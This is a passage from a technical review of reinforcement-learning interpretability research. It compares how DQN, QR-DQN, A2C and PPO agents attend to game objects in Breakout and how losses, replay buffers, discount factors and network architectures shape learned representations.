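Beylier and colleagues tested whether the difference in attention affects play by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. After every million training steps, they compared each agent's average reward over ten episodes with normal bricks and ten with recoloured ones. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as with normal bricks. As a control, they also recoloured the score display and the wall, which had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

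The control shows that DQN doesn't fail after every colour change, but not that A2C and PPO are more robust in general, because the researchers never recoloured anything those agents attended to heavily. An agent that relies on the ball might fail just as badly if the ball changed colour. Repeating the test with the ball and paddle recoloured would show whether A2C and PPO tolerate unfamiliar colours or make little use of the bricks.

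### Does predicting value draw attention to the bricks?

The most obvious explanation is that the two kinds of agent learn to output different things. DQN's outputs have to match expected future reward, which depends on how many bricks remain and how easily the ball can reach them. An actor only has to choose between moving left, moving right and staying put, and for that it mostly needs the ball and the paddle.

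Older work by Greydanus and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that the actor and critic attended to different regions even within the same agent, trained with A3C, an earlier relative of A2C. The network had four convolutional layers, a recurrent layer of 256 units and a single output layer for both the action preferences and the value. The actor and critic therefore shared all their hidden layers and experience, so their maps could differ only because of their output weights, which training had adjusted for different purposes.

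The researchers saved agents every ten million frames during training and compared their maps on the same scenes. In Breakout, the actor's and critic's maps were both unfocused at first. The actor then learned to attend to the ball and the paddle, and the critic to the upper left corner of the wall, where the agent dug its tunnel. In one game, the critic responded weakly to the whole screen until just before the agent began to tunnel. Twenty frames later it was attending to the far left of the wall, and it continued to for the next 70 frames.

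The order was similar in Space Invaders. The actor first attended to a new alien to aim at, while the critic still attended to one the agent had just shot. The critic shifted its attention to the new target only when the agent fired and a reward was near.

These observations come from a few videos, and the critic may not have learned the value of tunnelling. When Atrey and colleagues later shifted the bricks in Breakout, the saliency of their A2C agents didn't reliably follow the tunnel. The more basic finding, that the actor and critic depend on different parts of the screen, has some independent support. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) trained an agent whose network had several attention heads. After training, one head clearly affected the policy more, and another affected the value more. Blurring parts of the screen changed the policy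 most along the path the agent was about to take, and the value most along paths it might take later.

But A2C and PPO also have critics that must predict future reward. If predicting value were enough to make a network attend to the bricks, the layers that actor and critic share should attend to them too. One possible reason A2C and PPO scored only 20% is how Beylier and colleagues calculate the profile. They weight each hidden unit by its relevance to the output, and they describe the network they trace as the agent's policy, so units that matter only to the critic might hardly count.

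The checks with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring make this less likely. They measure the whole last shared layer, including the critic's units, and DQN and QR-DQN still had a much stronger preference for the bricks. SmoothGrad raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO, but Beylier and colleagues suspect that it spreads saliency from the ball and the score into the bricks. This is more plausible than an effect of the critic, which should also have appeared with plain gradients and blurring.

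So the critics in A2C and PPO apparently don't make the shared layer depend on the bricks nearly as much as DQN's layer does. They may have too little influence on it, because training multiplies the critic's error by 0.25 in A2C and 0.5 in PPO before adding it to the actor's. An experimenter could raise these multipliers and see whether attention to the bricks increases.

### The effect of the replay buffer

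DQN also learns from different data, because its replay buffer holds older experience. Beylier and colleagues tested the buffer's effect by training DQN agents on Breakout with four buffer sizes, using three agents for each size.

With the smaller buffers, DQN's attention to the bricks was as low as about 25%, close to the level of A2C and PPO. It rose to about 60% with buffers of 100,000 steps, the size used in the main experiment, or a million. The agents reached similar scores, but those with smaller buffers coped better when the bricks changed colour. This strengthens the link between attention and behaviour, because the agents that depended less on the bricks were again more robust, this time among agents trained with the same algorithm.

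Three agents per buffer size is a small sample, but the 35-point difference is large, and the agents in the main experiment varied little within each algorithm. Beylier and colleagues also mention that in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues had already linked the strategies DQN learns in Breakout to the size of its replay buffer and to network depth.

Changing the buffer size doesn't change the loss (the rule for computing the error) or how many times the agent uses each step of its experience. DQN draws 32 examples after every four steps of play, so if a single game supplies the data, the agent uses each step about 32/4 = 8 times before discarding it. A larger buffer spreads these eight uses over a longer period.

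Beylier and colleagues point out that a small buffer contains mostly recent experience, which brings DQN closer to algorithms that learn only from their current policy. They don't test why older experience would make the bricks more important. One possibility is that a large buffer holds games at many different stages, so the bricks help the network tell valuable situations from less valuable ones. A small buffer may hold only a few stretches of play in which the wall hardly changes.

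However, A2C and PPO each played 100 games in parallel, which would often have been at different stages too. If variety alone drew attention to the bricks, these agents should have attended to them more. Perhaps variety matters only for an agent that learns values, or perhaps experience from older policies matters instead. Filling a small buffer from many parallel games would help to separate these explanations, because the examples would be varied but recent.

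### What the loss contributes

Together, the main experiment and the buffer test give three of the four combinations of loss and data. These are the shares of attention that the agents gave to the bricks:

| | Recent experience | Recent and older experience |
|---|---|---|
| DQN's loss | about 25% | about 60% |
| Loss of A2C or PPO | about 20% | not measured |

When agents train on recent experience, changing the loss makes a difference of only about 5 points, while changing the buffer size makes a difference of 35. Even the 5 points may not come from the loss, because a DQN with a small buffer still isn't quite the same as an agent that uses each step once and then discards it.

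The loss may still matter. If an agent trained with A2C's loss on older experience also reached 55% or 60%, the data would explain nearly all of the difference. If it stayed at 20%, the bricks would become important only when an agent both learns values and has a large buffer. Greydanus and colleagues' maps make the second outcome plausible, since an actor has less use for the bricks whatever data it receives.

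Measuring the fourth combination with A2C would require a correction as well as a buffer. The basic policy gradient assumes that the current policy chose the actions, so uncorrected experience from older policies would bias its updates. Soft actor-critic, which the driving agents used, already learns from a buffer. Its actor and critic losses differ from A2C's, but it could still show whether an actor trained on old experience attends to the bricks.

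The test also only partly explains QR-DQN's attention to the bricks. A smaller buffer affected it less than it affected DQN's, and Beylier and colleagues suggest that additional factors are involved. QR-DQN's loss may be one of them. To predict a distribution of returns, the agent has to learn how likely good and bad outcomes are, and the bricks may help with that. But QR-DQN also ran with different settings, which may have affected its attention too.

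### Settings that differ between the algorithms

Comparing algorithms together with their settings, as Beylier and colleagues do, makes sense for someone who has to choose between DQN and PPO as people normally use them. It's less useful for finding the cause of a difference, because several settings change at once:

| | A2C | PPO | DQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
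| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Buffer size (steps) | none | none | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Examples drawn from the buffer at a time | none | none | 32 | 64 |
| Interval between target network updates (steps) | none | none | 1,000 | 10,000 |

DQN's learning rate is a seventh of A2C's and twice QR-DQN's. QR-DQN keeps its target network fixed ten times as long as DQN does and uses batches twice as large. Any of these settings might help explain why DQN returned to the bricks earlier than QR-DQN and scored only half as much. The high R values imply that algorithms of the same family also differ, and those differences could come from the settings too.

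For most of these settings, the study can't show whether they contributed to the differences in attention, because the researchers varied only the buffer on its own in the Atari games. The discount factor can't explain the main contrast in Breakout, since A2C and DQN both used 0.99.

### The discount factor and human gaze

The discount factor can matter a great deal in other comparisons, though. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2021) compared the attention of PPO agents with that of human experts on six Atari games. The researchers trained a network on recorded eye movements to predict where a person would look in any frame. They made saliency maps of the agents by blurring and correlated them pixel by pixel with the predicted human attention maps.

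Before training, the correlation between the agents' attention and human gaze averaged 0.17, because the untrained networks already responded to conspicuous parts of the image. Training raised the average to 0.32. The agents' scores and their similarity to human gaze mostly rose together, with an average correlation of 0.81 over the course of training.

Despite this correlation, looking at the wrong things explained agents' failures in only some games. Just before the agent lost a life, its attention was less human-like than usual in Montezuma's Revenge but more human-like in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent attended to the ghost as a person would and then ran into it.

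The researchers then varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9999, training five agents at each setting. A reward 100 steps away keeps almost none of its value at a discount factor of 0.9, 37% at 0.99 and 99% at 0.9999. Attention was most human-like at 0.9 overall, though the best discount factor differed between games.

In Breakout, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while those with 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left, which matters only much later. Agents with 0.99 attended to both. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 or higher attended to the oxygen bar, which was less urgent than an approaching enemy. Agents with 0.9 attended to the enemy and scored 15% more than those with 0.99.

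Agents with a discount factor of 0.9999 played poorly even after 200 million steps, so some of their unusual attention may reflect a lack of skill. The comparison between 0.9 and 0.99 is more reliable, and it shows that changing the discount factor can redirect an agent's attention even when the network, the game's rewards and the type of loss stay the same. The data still change, because agents that plan differently reach different situations.

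Human gaze is an imperfect standard for judging an agent's attention. People can keep an object in mind without looking at it, so the oxygen bar may matter to a player who rarely glances at it. The predicted gaze also has a correlation of only 0.56 with the players' actual gaze. An agent's attention therefore doesn't necessarily get worse when it moves away from human gaze.

### Do value-based agents attend to the score?

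The researchers also tested agents that others had trained with DQN, A2C, two other value-based algorithms (C51 and Rainbow) and two evolutionary algorithms. Agents with higher scores tended to have more human-like attention. The correlation averaged 0.63 over five games but ranged from 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.30 in Frostbite, where it was not statistically significant. This is another reason to compare algorithms only when their agents play about equally well.

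The comparison with human gaze can't fully show whether value-based and policy-gradient agents attend to different things, because the researchers removed one of the differences. They write that algorithms such as DQN attend to the displayed score because these algorithms output values. To make the comparison fair, they cut the score out of all agents' maps. They also lacked the computing resources to repeat their experiments on training and the discount factor with other algorithms.

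Beylier and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) have since tracked DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents through training and kept the score in the attention profile. In Breakout, attention to the score fell early in training with all four algorithms, and recolouring the score did not hurt performance. These results don't support the idea that value-based agents generally rely on the score.

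They don't rule it out either. The gaze study used blurring, and in the custom Pong games blurring assigned much more importance to the agent's score than layer-wise relevance propagation did. An agent might also recognise the digits even after their colour changes. A better test would change the number itself, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar, and compare how much reward DQN and A2C agents lose.

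## Do different losses build different representations in the same network?

In the Breakout experiments, the loss had little effect on attention as long as the agents learned from recent experience, but it may still affect what a network stores. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave an agent's actor and critic separate networks of the same design. After training, the networks differed mainly in their information about which level the agent was playing, and much less in their information about the value of its situation.

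### Six squares and a goal

A corridor example shows what each loss requires. The corridor has six squares, with the goal between the third and fourth. Reaching the goal gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | right | right | right | left | left | left |
| Value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

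The actor has to separate squares with different best actions, so it may give squares 1, 2 and 3 the same representation, and likewise 4, 5 and 6. The critic has to separate squares with different values, so it may merge 3 with 4, 2 with 5, and 1 with 6. The critic's three groups encode how far away the goal is but not which side it is on, so an actor that had only those groups would go the right way half the time.

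We can quantify this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the agent is in each square equally often, the actor's two groups carry 1 bit of information about which square it is in, and the critic's three groups carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The mutual information between the critic's groups and the best action is zero. A layer shared by the actor and critic therefore needs 2.58 bits, enough to tell all six squares apart. DQN's network needs the same amount because it outputs a value for each action. In square 3, for example, it outputs 0.81 for left and 1 for right, and in square 4 it outputs the reverse.

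Each loss allows these groupings but does not require them. An untrained network already responds differently to most squares, and the gradient does not push it to remove distinctions that don't increase the loss. How much an actor actually discards has to be measured.

When the actor and the critic share a network, the stronger error signal can also dominate what the shared layers learn. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a dominant critic loss may produce features that predict value well but are poor for improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training. Saliency maps of an agent with shared layers can't show which features either loss would have produced alone, so it helps to give the actor and the critic separate networks.

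### What each part stores when separated

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on the 16 Procgen games, with 200 levels and 25 million steps per game. They used PPO and two related algorithms, each with a shared network and with separate ones. After training, they recorded each agent's play and estimated the mutual information between the last layer's features and four facts about the game. The changes for PPO, relative to the shared network, were:

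| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from this point on | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one frame to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor specialised in actions, while the critic specialised in the level and in how one state leads to the next. The critic's specialisation makes sense because a state's value depends on the states that follow it.

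The 96% drop is probably an overestimate, though. The separate actor still stored about half of the available information about the level, and consecutive frames always come from the same level, so its features should carry some information about which frames are consecutive. Garcin and colleagues note that their estimator sometimes underestimates information in high-dimensional images, and it may have done so here.

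The row on returns doesn't fit the corridor example. Once separated from the critic, the actor had no value loss, yet its features held 37% more information about future return. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data the agents collected. The critic still influences the actor's policy through the advantage, and agents with separate networks ended up in situations where the frames themselves contained more information about the return.

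To separate this effect from a change in the features, they divided the information in the features by the information available in the frames. By this measure the actor hardly changed: it kept 89% of the available information about the return in the shared network and 90% in its own. The same measure also allows a comparison of actor and critic within each algorithm:

| Share of available information kept | Level | Return | Action |
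|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, actor | 52% | 90% | 99.9% |
| PPO, critic | 88% | 94% | 86% |
| PPG, actor | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| PPG, critic | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| DCPG, actor | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| DCPG, critic | 82% | 99.5% | 92% |

PPG (phasic policy gradient) alternates normal PPO updates with a phase that also trains the actor's network to predict value. DCPG is a variant that trains on delayed value targets. The actor and critic are more alike in these methods than in PPO, which is unsurprising because both networks learn from values.

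Even PPO's actor kept nearly as much value information as its critic, and the gap of 4 points is within the margin of error. The actor kept less information about which level it was in, and that gap of 36 points is larger than the margin of error. So the actor discarded mostly the identity of the level, although its loss allowed it to discard more.

Some of that gap may come from the training schedule. In Procgen, the shared PPO network made three passes over each batch of experience, whereas with separate networks the actor made one and the critic nine. More passes give a network more opportunity to memorise particular levels. Garcin and colleagues found that in PPG the extra updates were the main reason the actor stored more about the level. They also report the same specialisation in agents tested on simulated robots in Brax, where the PPO actor and critic each made one pass. The schedule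 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may have inflated the Procgen numbers.

### Why the level matters for generalisation

Garcin and colleagues explain the link to generalisation with an imaginary assembly line. An agent accepts or rejects parts, and each level has its own specifications and number of parts. The best actor needs only two internal states, one for parts it should accept and one for parts it should reject. The critic also needs the number of parts left, because each is another chance of reward. That number depends on the level, so recognising the level helps the critic.

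Recognising the level is a risky shortcut for the actor. The actor might learn that a line with three objects must be level 1, and that it should reject the triangle in level 1. This works on the training levels but fails on new ones. If the critic and actor share features, the critic's loss keeps the features that identify the level available to the actor.

They also prove a limit on the damage. If L is the set of training levels and Z the actor's features, then

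average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² · I(Z;L) / |L|)

Here I(Z;L) is the mutual information between features and level, |L| is the number of training levels, and no state's value exceeds D/2 in absolute value. With 200 levels, absolute values of at most 10 (so D = 20) and 1 nat of information (about 1.44 bits), the difference can be at most √(2 × 400 × 1/200) = 2 points. Reducing the information by 20%, as separation did for PPO's actor, lowers the limit to 1.79.

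This is a worst case, and it doesn't predict which agent will generalise best. Separate networks improved PPO's scores on both training and unseen levels. A separated agent outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so network size alone doesn't explain the gain. But PPG and DCPG also improved performance, even though their actors stored more about the level than PPO's did. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the large, varied batches on which these two algorithms learn values. Such batches favour value information that holds across levels. Training the actor on values over small batches did not have the same benefit.

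Additional training objectives gave broadly similar results. One, MICo, arranges features so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. Applying it to PPO's actor raised the share of level information from 52% to 85%, and it generally lowered performance across the algorithms. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the frames, improved scores with all three algorithms but hardly changed any of the four kinds of information. An actor can therefore generalise better without a visible change in these measures, so they capture only part of what makes a representation useful.

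### How temporal-difference learning shapes features

The loss can also affect features through the way it computes its targets. DQN uses temporal-difference learning, in which the target for a state includes the network's own estimate for the next state. A Monte Carlo target is the return that the agent went on to collect. For a fixed policy, both methods aim to learn the same values, but their estimates change differently during training. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) analyses these changes and illustrates them with a two-state environment.

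A two-state example shows where the difference comes from. At each step the agent stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to the other with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the estimates for both states are too low by 1. The next state's estimate is then also too low by 1, so the target is too low by 0.9 and the temporal-difference error is 0.1. Now suppose one estimate is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1. The two mistakes partly cancel in the target, which is off by 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.72 on average, and the average error is 0.28. With Monte Carlo targets, the average error is 1 in both cases.

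Temporal-difference learning therefore corrects an error shared by both states almost three times more slowly than a difference between their errors. If the estimates start out too low by 3 and 1, the average error is 2. When temporal-difference learning has reduced that average to 1.21, the estimates are too low by 1.46 and 0.97. When Monte Carlo reaches the same average, they are too low by 1.82 and 0.61, still in the ratio of 3 to 1.

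The same arithmetic carries over to features under some strong assumptions. The policy stays fixed, the algorithm updates all states equally often, the reward is zero, and each state's features can change independently. The network also has many outputs whose weights are random and fixed. If Φ is a table with one row of features per state, and P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, the average update with suitably scaled outputs is

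ΔΦ = −α(Φ − γPΦ)

Each state's features move towards the discounted average of the features of the states that follow it. States that often lead to one another therefore develop more similar features, and the features come to reflect the environment's transitions. With Monte Carlo targets the update is just −αΦ, so all features shrink by the same proportion and the transitions do not affect them.

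None of these assumptions holds for real agents. Their policies change, their states share weights, and in most games they receive some reward, so their features are trained to predict something other than zero. The result is best read as a tendency that other influences can override.

Lyle and colleagues used their analysis to choose auxiliary tasks for environments with rare rewards. Auxiliary tasks are extra predictions that a network learns alongside its main one. In Atari games, they obtained strong performance by training the network to also predict the future totals of random signals (random cumulants). In the calculation above, such signals would provide non-zero targets for the features even when the game gives no reward. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) extends the framework to the question of when agents memorise their training observations.

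### Can the loss alone reduce feature rank?

The calculation is also relevant to feature rank, the number of independent directions that a layer uses. Kumar and colleagues (2020) reported that feature rank can fall during training in value-based agents, and Moalla and colleagues (2024) reported the same for PPO. The loss, the changing data or the network could cause this fall.

In the two-state example, changing only the loss changes the rank of the representation, even with the same data, network and reward. Suppose the layer has two units, each of which initially responds to a different state. The direction that both states share and the direction that distinguishes them are then equally strong, so the rank is 2 by the 99% rule. Under temporal-difference learning, the shared direction shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and the distinguishing direction at 0.28. Once the learning rate times the number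 of updates reaches 26, the shared direction makes up more than 99% of the total and the rank is 1. With Monte Carlo targets, both directions shrink at the same rate and the rank stays at 2.

This explanation fits value-based agents with rare rewards better than PPO. PPO usually blends the two kinds of target with a setting of 0.95, where 1 would be pure Monte Carlo. In the example, the two directions then shrink at rates of 0.69 and 0.89. The rank would still eventually fall to 1, but by then even the stronger direction would be about ten million times weaker than at the start, so hardly any features would remain. Something else probably contributes to the decline in PPO. The data are an obvious candidate, since an agent that repeats the same behaviour sees fewer kinds of situation and needs to make fewer distinctions.

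To isolate the effect of the loss in a real network, an experimenter could record one set of experience and train two copies of the network on it, one with each kind of target. Because the recorded data is fixed, shifting data could not explain a difference between the copies. Repeating the comparison with a second architecture would show whether the architecture matters too.

### One visual network, eight kinds of training

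Reinforcement learning can also leave a network with high-dimensional representations, as Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) found in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*. They studied a virtual rodent that runs, jumps and forages in four tasks, and trained copies of its convolutional vision network in seven other ways, without reward-driven behaviour. The copies learned from images generated by the trained rodent, so differences in the scenes can't easily explain the results.

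The researchers showed all the networks the same 2,048 test images. They then counted how many principal components, which are independent directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them, account for 85% of the variance in the last layer:

| What the network learned | Number of outputs | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward | 1 | 1.3 |
| Predict the rodent's orientation | 3 | 3.7 |
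| Classify which task it is in | 4 | 4.3 |
| All three of these | 8 | 7 |
| Tell whether two images are consecutive | 1 | 5.3 |
| Reconstruct the image (variational autoencoder) | full image | 8 |
| Reconstruct the image (plain autoencoder) | full image | 10.7 |
| Earn reward in all four tasks | 38 | 22 |

The first and last rows differ sharply, even though both networks learned from reward. A network that only has to predict the next reward can compress an image to little more than one number, while one that has to earn reward keeps 22 dimensions.

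The reward-trained network also responded more sparsely, meaning that each unit reacted to fewer images. Lindsay and colleagues measured this for a unit with responses r₁ to rₙ by

s = (1 − (Σr)² / (n · Σr²)) / (1 − 1/n)

A unit that responds with 4 to one image and 0 to three others has a sparsity of 1. If it responds with 2 to two of the images and 0 to the other two, its sparsity is 0.67. If it responds equally to all four, its sparsity is 0.

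Representational similarity analysis compares networks by which images they treat as alike. By this measure, the reward-trained network was on average the least similar to the others, especially in the first three of the four layers measured. All the networks grew less alike in later layers, which are closer to the loss. Even untrained networks were fairly similar to trained ones in the earlier layers, so a good part of what those layers compute comes from the architecture.

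It's less certain that reward caused the high dimensionality, because the number of components in the supervised networks closely follows the number of outputs, and the rodent has 38 outputs for its movements. To check this, Lindsay and colleagues trained the same visual network to copy the rodent's actions. It did very poorly from images alone. When they added information about the rodent's body, the combined network didn't use the images at all and still predicted the actions moderately well. Vision therefore seems to guide the rodent's longer-term goals rather than its next movement, but the test couldn't show what representations a supervised visual network with 38 useful outputs would form.

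Untrained networks also had high dimensionality in the last layer, so supervised training may have removed dimensions that reward training merely preserved. The comparison also uses only one reward-trained network, against three copies of each of the others. Those copies were very similar to one another, which makes a chance result less likely.

### The same decision, learned from rewards or from answers

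Lindsay and colleagues compared networks that had learned different things, while *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained on the same task. A recurrent network of 250 units receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to judge. After a delay, it has to report the direction of that signal. One group of networks learned from rewards with PPO, and another learned by supervised learning, with the correct output given at every step. Each network trained until it reached 95% accuracy, so differences in skill can't explain the results.

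The researchers then held the signals constant for much longer than in training. Activity in the supervised networks almost always settled into a fixed pattern, while activity in the PPO networks often kept oscillating without ever exactly repeating itself, particularly when the signals were ambiguous. In PPO networks, the groups of units that responded to each direction were about equal in size, but in supervised networks they were usually unequal.

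A larger spread of initial weights made oscillation much more common in PPO networks but had almost no effect on supervised ones. The effect of the loss therefore depends on the initial weights. Testing only a narrow spread would have shown a smaller difference between the two methods.

Kononov and colleagues attribute the oscillations to exploration and believe they help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, but acknowledge they haven't tested whether the network needs them. Exploration is only one of several differences between PPO and supervised learning. Rewards give the network less information than correct answers do, so PPO's updates are noisier and it may need more updates to reach 95%. PPO also trains a critic. A supervised network with noise added to its updates would be a useful comparison, because if it also began to oscillate, exploration would not be the reason.

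*Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* also compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, but in a motor task. The researchers trained recurrent networks to control a simulated primate arm and compared their activity with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making the same movements. Only the reward-trained networks matched the monkeys in both the geometry of the activity and how it changed over time. Their activity was close to the boundary between stable and chaotic, which is broadly consistent with the oscillations in the decision task. They also adapted much as the monkeys did when the movement was disturbed, while the supervised networks did not.

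The match with the monkeys depended critically on giving the simulated arm realistic biomechanical properties, so learning from reward alone was not enough to produce brain-like activity.

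## What does changing only the architecture do?

Many researchers have changed the network while keeping the learning method fixed, but most compared only the scores. The few who also examined attention, hidden layers or behaviour in altered games found differences that can't always be seen in scores. Architecture can affect how soon an agent comes to depend on an object, and which of several equally rewarding strategies it learns.

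### What an untrained network already does

Researchers can compute saliency maps for a network with random weights and train probes on its hidden layers. Because the network has never received a reward, whatever they find comes from the architecture, the random weights and the input. To show that training made an agent attend to the ball in a game, they have to show that it attends to the ball more than it did before training.

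The correction is a subtraction. Suppose two networks learn the same game and give the ball these invented shares of their attention:

| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Transformer | 25% | 45% | +20 points |

The trained transformer attends to the ball slightly more than the trained convolutional network does, but it was already 15 points ahead before training. Training therefore had a larger effect on the convolutional network.

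Both measurements have to use the same frames, as those of Beylier and colleagues do. The comparison should use shares of attention instead of raw relevance, because a trained DQN usually predicts higher values than an untrained one, which raises the relevance of every object at once. Random weights can favour an object by chance, so the figure for untrained networks should be an average over several of them.

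Probe accuracy needs the same correction. If a probe reads the ball's direction with 95% accuracy after training and 80% before, training added only 15 points. But a network that starts with high accuracy has less room to improve, so it's best to report both numbers.

Subtracting initial attention from final attention can also hide learning. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues' agents first attended less to the bricks, and DQN's attention later returned to them. If DQN's share of attention on the bricks had both started and ended at 60%, the change would be zero, even though training had removed the preference and then restored it. Measuring attention throughout training avoids this mistake.

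Subtracting the baseline leaves the effect of training as a whole, including the algorithm and the data. Isolating the effect of the reward requires a second group of agents trained with a different reward, as in the Pong experiment. Both groups in that experiment used the same network, so their baselines were the same on average and cancel out when the groups are compared. The baseline matters most when the architectures differ.

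A network that has already learned from other data should be compared with its state just before reinforcement learning. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) tracked vision-language models through reinforcement learning with probes at 11 checkpoints. Probe accuracy stayed roughly flat in the part that processes images but rose in two layers of the language model. In one environment, the image part scored at least 97.8% throughout, so a probe used only at the end would have made that accuracy look like a result of reinforcement learning.

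### Three networks for Breakout

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared the attention of DQN agents with three different networks. They called them Nature, NIPS and Small. The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes and leave out biases:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Hidden fully connected layer | Weights |
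|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 3 | 512 units | 1.69 million |
| NIPS | 2 | 256 units | 0.68 million |
| Small | 3 | none | 0.09 million |

They saved each agent after every 100,000 updates, a period they call an epoch, and tested all the saved versions on the same frames from a trained agent's games. For each object they calculated

r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

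An r of 1 means the object's pixels are as relevant as the average pixel. If a ball region of 25 pixels receives 5% of the relevance in a frame of 84 × 84 pixels, r is 0.05 × 7,056/25 ≈ 14. Because r is measured per pixel, it can't be compared directly with the attention profile, which adds up relevance over the whole object.

The Nature agents came to depend on the ball first and the paddle a few epochs later. From about the 40th to the 80th epoch, their attention to the tunnel also grew. The tunnel is the cleared parts of the wall's outermost columns, through which the ball can reach the top of the screen and score repeatedly.

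With the NIPS network, attention to the ball and paddle developed about five epochs later than with the Nature network. Attention to the tunnel grew in two stages and ended higher. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that having fewer convolutional layers slows object recognition but doesn't prevent the agent from learning a strategy afterwards.

The Small agents attended to the ball and paddle very early, but never to the tunnel. They also played worse than people, returning about three balls out of four.

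One possible reason is that the Small network can't represent how a tunnel matters more when the ball is in a particular place far away from it. Each unit in the last convolutional layer covers 36 × 36 pixels, and the network adds up these units' contributions to get a value for each action. It could still learn that a tunnel is valuable in general, so its architecture doesn't rule out attention to the tunnel.

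The agent's experience may matter more. An agent that returns three balls out of four makes ten returns in a row only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so it rarely gets to use a tunnel. Training the Small network on recorded games from a Nature agent would show whether it lacked capacity or experience.

The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the three networks also differ greatly in size. The first measurement came after 100,000 updates, so there is no untrained baseline either. This is a problem for comparing the amounts of attention, but less so for the order in which objects became important.

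The result for the tunnel also depends on the saliency method. The tunnel consists of black pixels, which receive relevance only because Lapuschkin and colleagues used a special rule for the first layer. When they repeated the measurement with gradients on the Nature agents, the tunnel received no weight in any of them.

### Architecture against buffer size

Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained DQN with replay buffers of 50,000, 1 million and 5 million steps. Attention shifted to the tunnel in all cases. With the smallest buffer, the shift began earlier and was smaller and more gradual. With the largest, it came later and more abruptly, and the tunnel ended up with the most attention.

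They attribute the delay to the many clumsy early games still in a large buffer. A small buffer discards these games sooner but holds too few examples of skilled play. Beylier and colleagues later found that larger buffers increased DQN's attention to the bricks, so both studies link larger buffers to more attention there.

The two experiments used the same game and measure, so they can be roughly compared. Switching from the Nature network to the NIPS network and making the buffer a hundred times larger both changed when and how far attention shifted to the tunnel, but it still shifted. Only agents with the Small network showed no shift, and they never learned to play well.

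### Convolutional networks and transformers

The clearest comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers trained from scratch date from 2021 and 2022 and report scores. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) replaced the convolutional layers with a four-layer transformer of roughly the same size. With DrQ, one of the algorithms tested, the transformer agents overfitted more to their training environment.

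*Evaluating Vision Transformer Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (Tao, Reda and van de Panne, 2022) also found that convolutional agents generally did better than transformers, although extra training tasks helped the transformers. In *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022), agents had only 100,000 steps to learn each of ten Atari games. When all the networks started from random weights, two convolutional networks learned fastest and the transformer was far behind.

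One would expect these results if a transformer first has to learn that nearby pixels belong together. They are weak evidence about longer training, in which a transformer might catch up, and they don't show what either network attended to. The CoinRun comparison in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* included attention maps of a transformer agent, but that agent also had an exploration bonus.

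Newer work often pretrains the transformer on other images. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a convolutional network trained from scratch with two pretrained models. The networks differ in size, prior training and image resolution as well as architecture, so the comparison can help someone choose a model but can't isolate the effect of architecture. *PlayTrain* (2026) tests two convolutional networks with each of two algorithms on 24 games. This separates the effect of architecture from that of the algorithm, but the paper compares the networks only by their learning curves.

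*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (May 2026) is an exception that measured internals, though both of its networks are convolutional. It compares Impala, a common network for Procgen games, with a variant called Impoola, using the same algorithm. After its convolutional layers, Impala has separate weights for every position in the image. Doubling the image's width and height therefore quadruples the number of these weights. Impoola instead averages each filter's responses over the whole image, so the number stays the same.

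At higher resolutions, Impoola's attention focused more on the objects that mattered for the task. Impala's gradients were more spread out, and more of its units became inactive. Impoola also performed better overall and generalised better to new levels. The difference resembles the toy example of the lit pixel, in which a network with separate weights for each position learned nothing about the ball's other positions. But Impoola's attention could also have been more focused because its agents were more skilled.

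### Testing the locality bias directly

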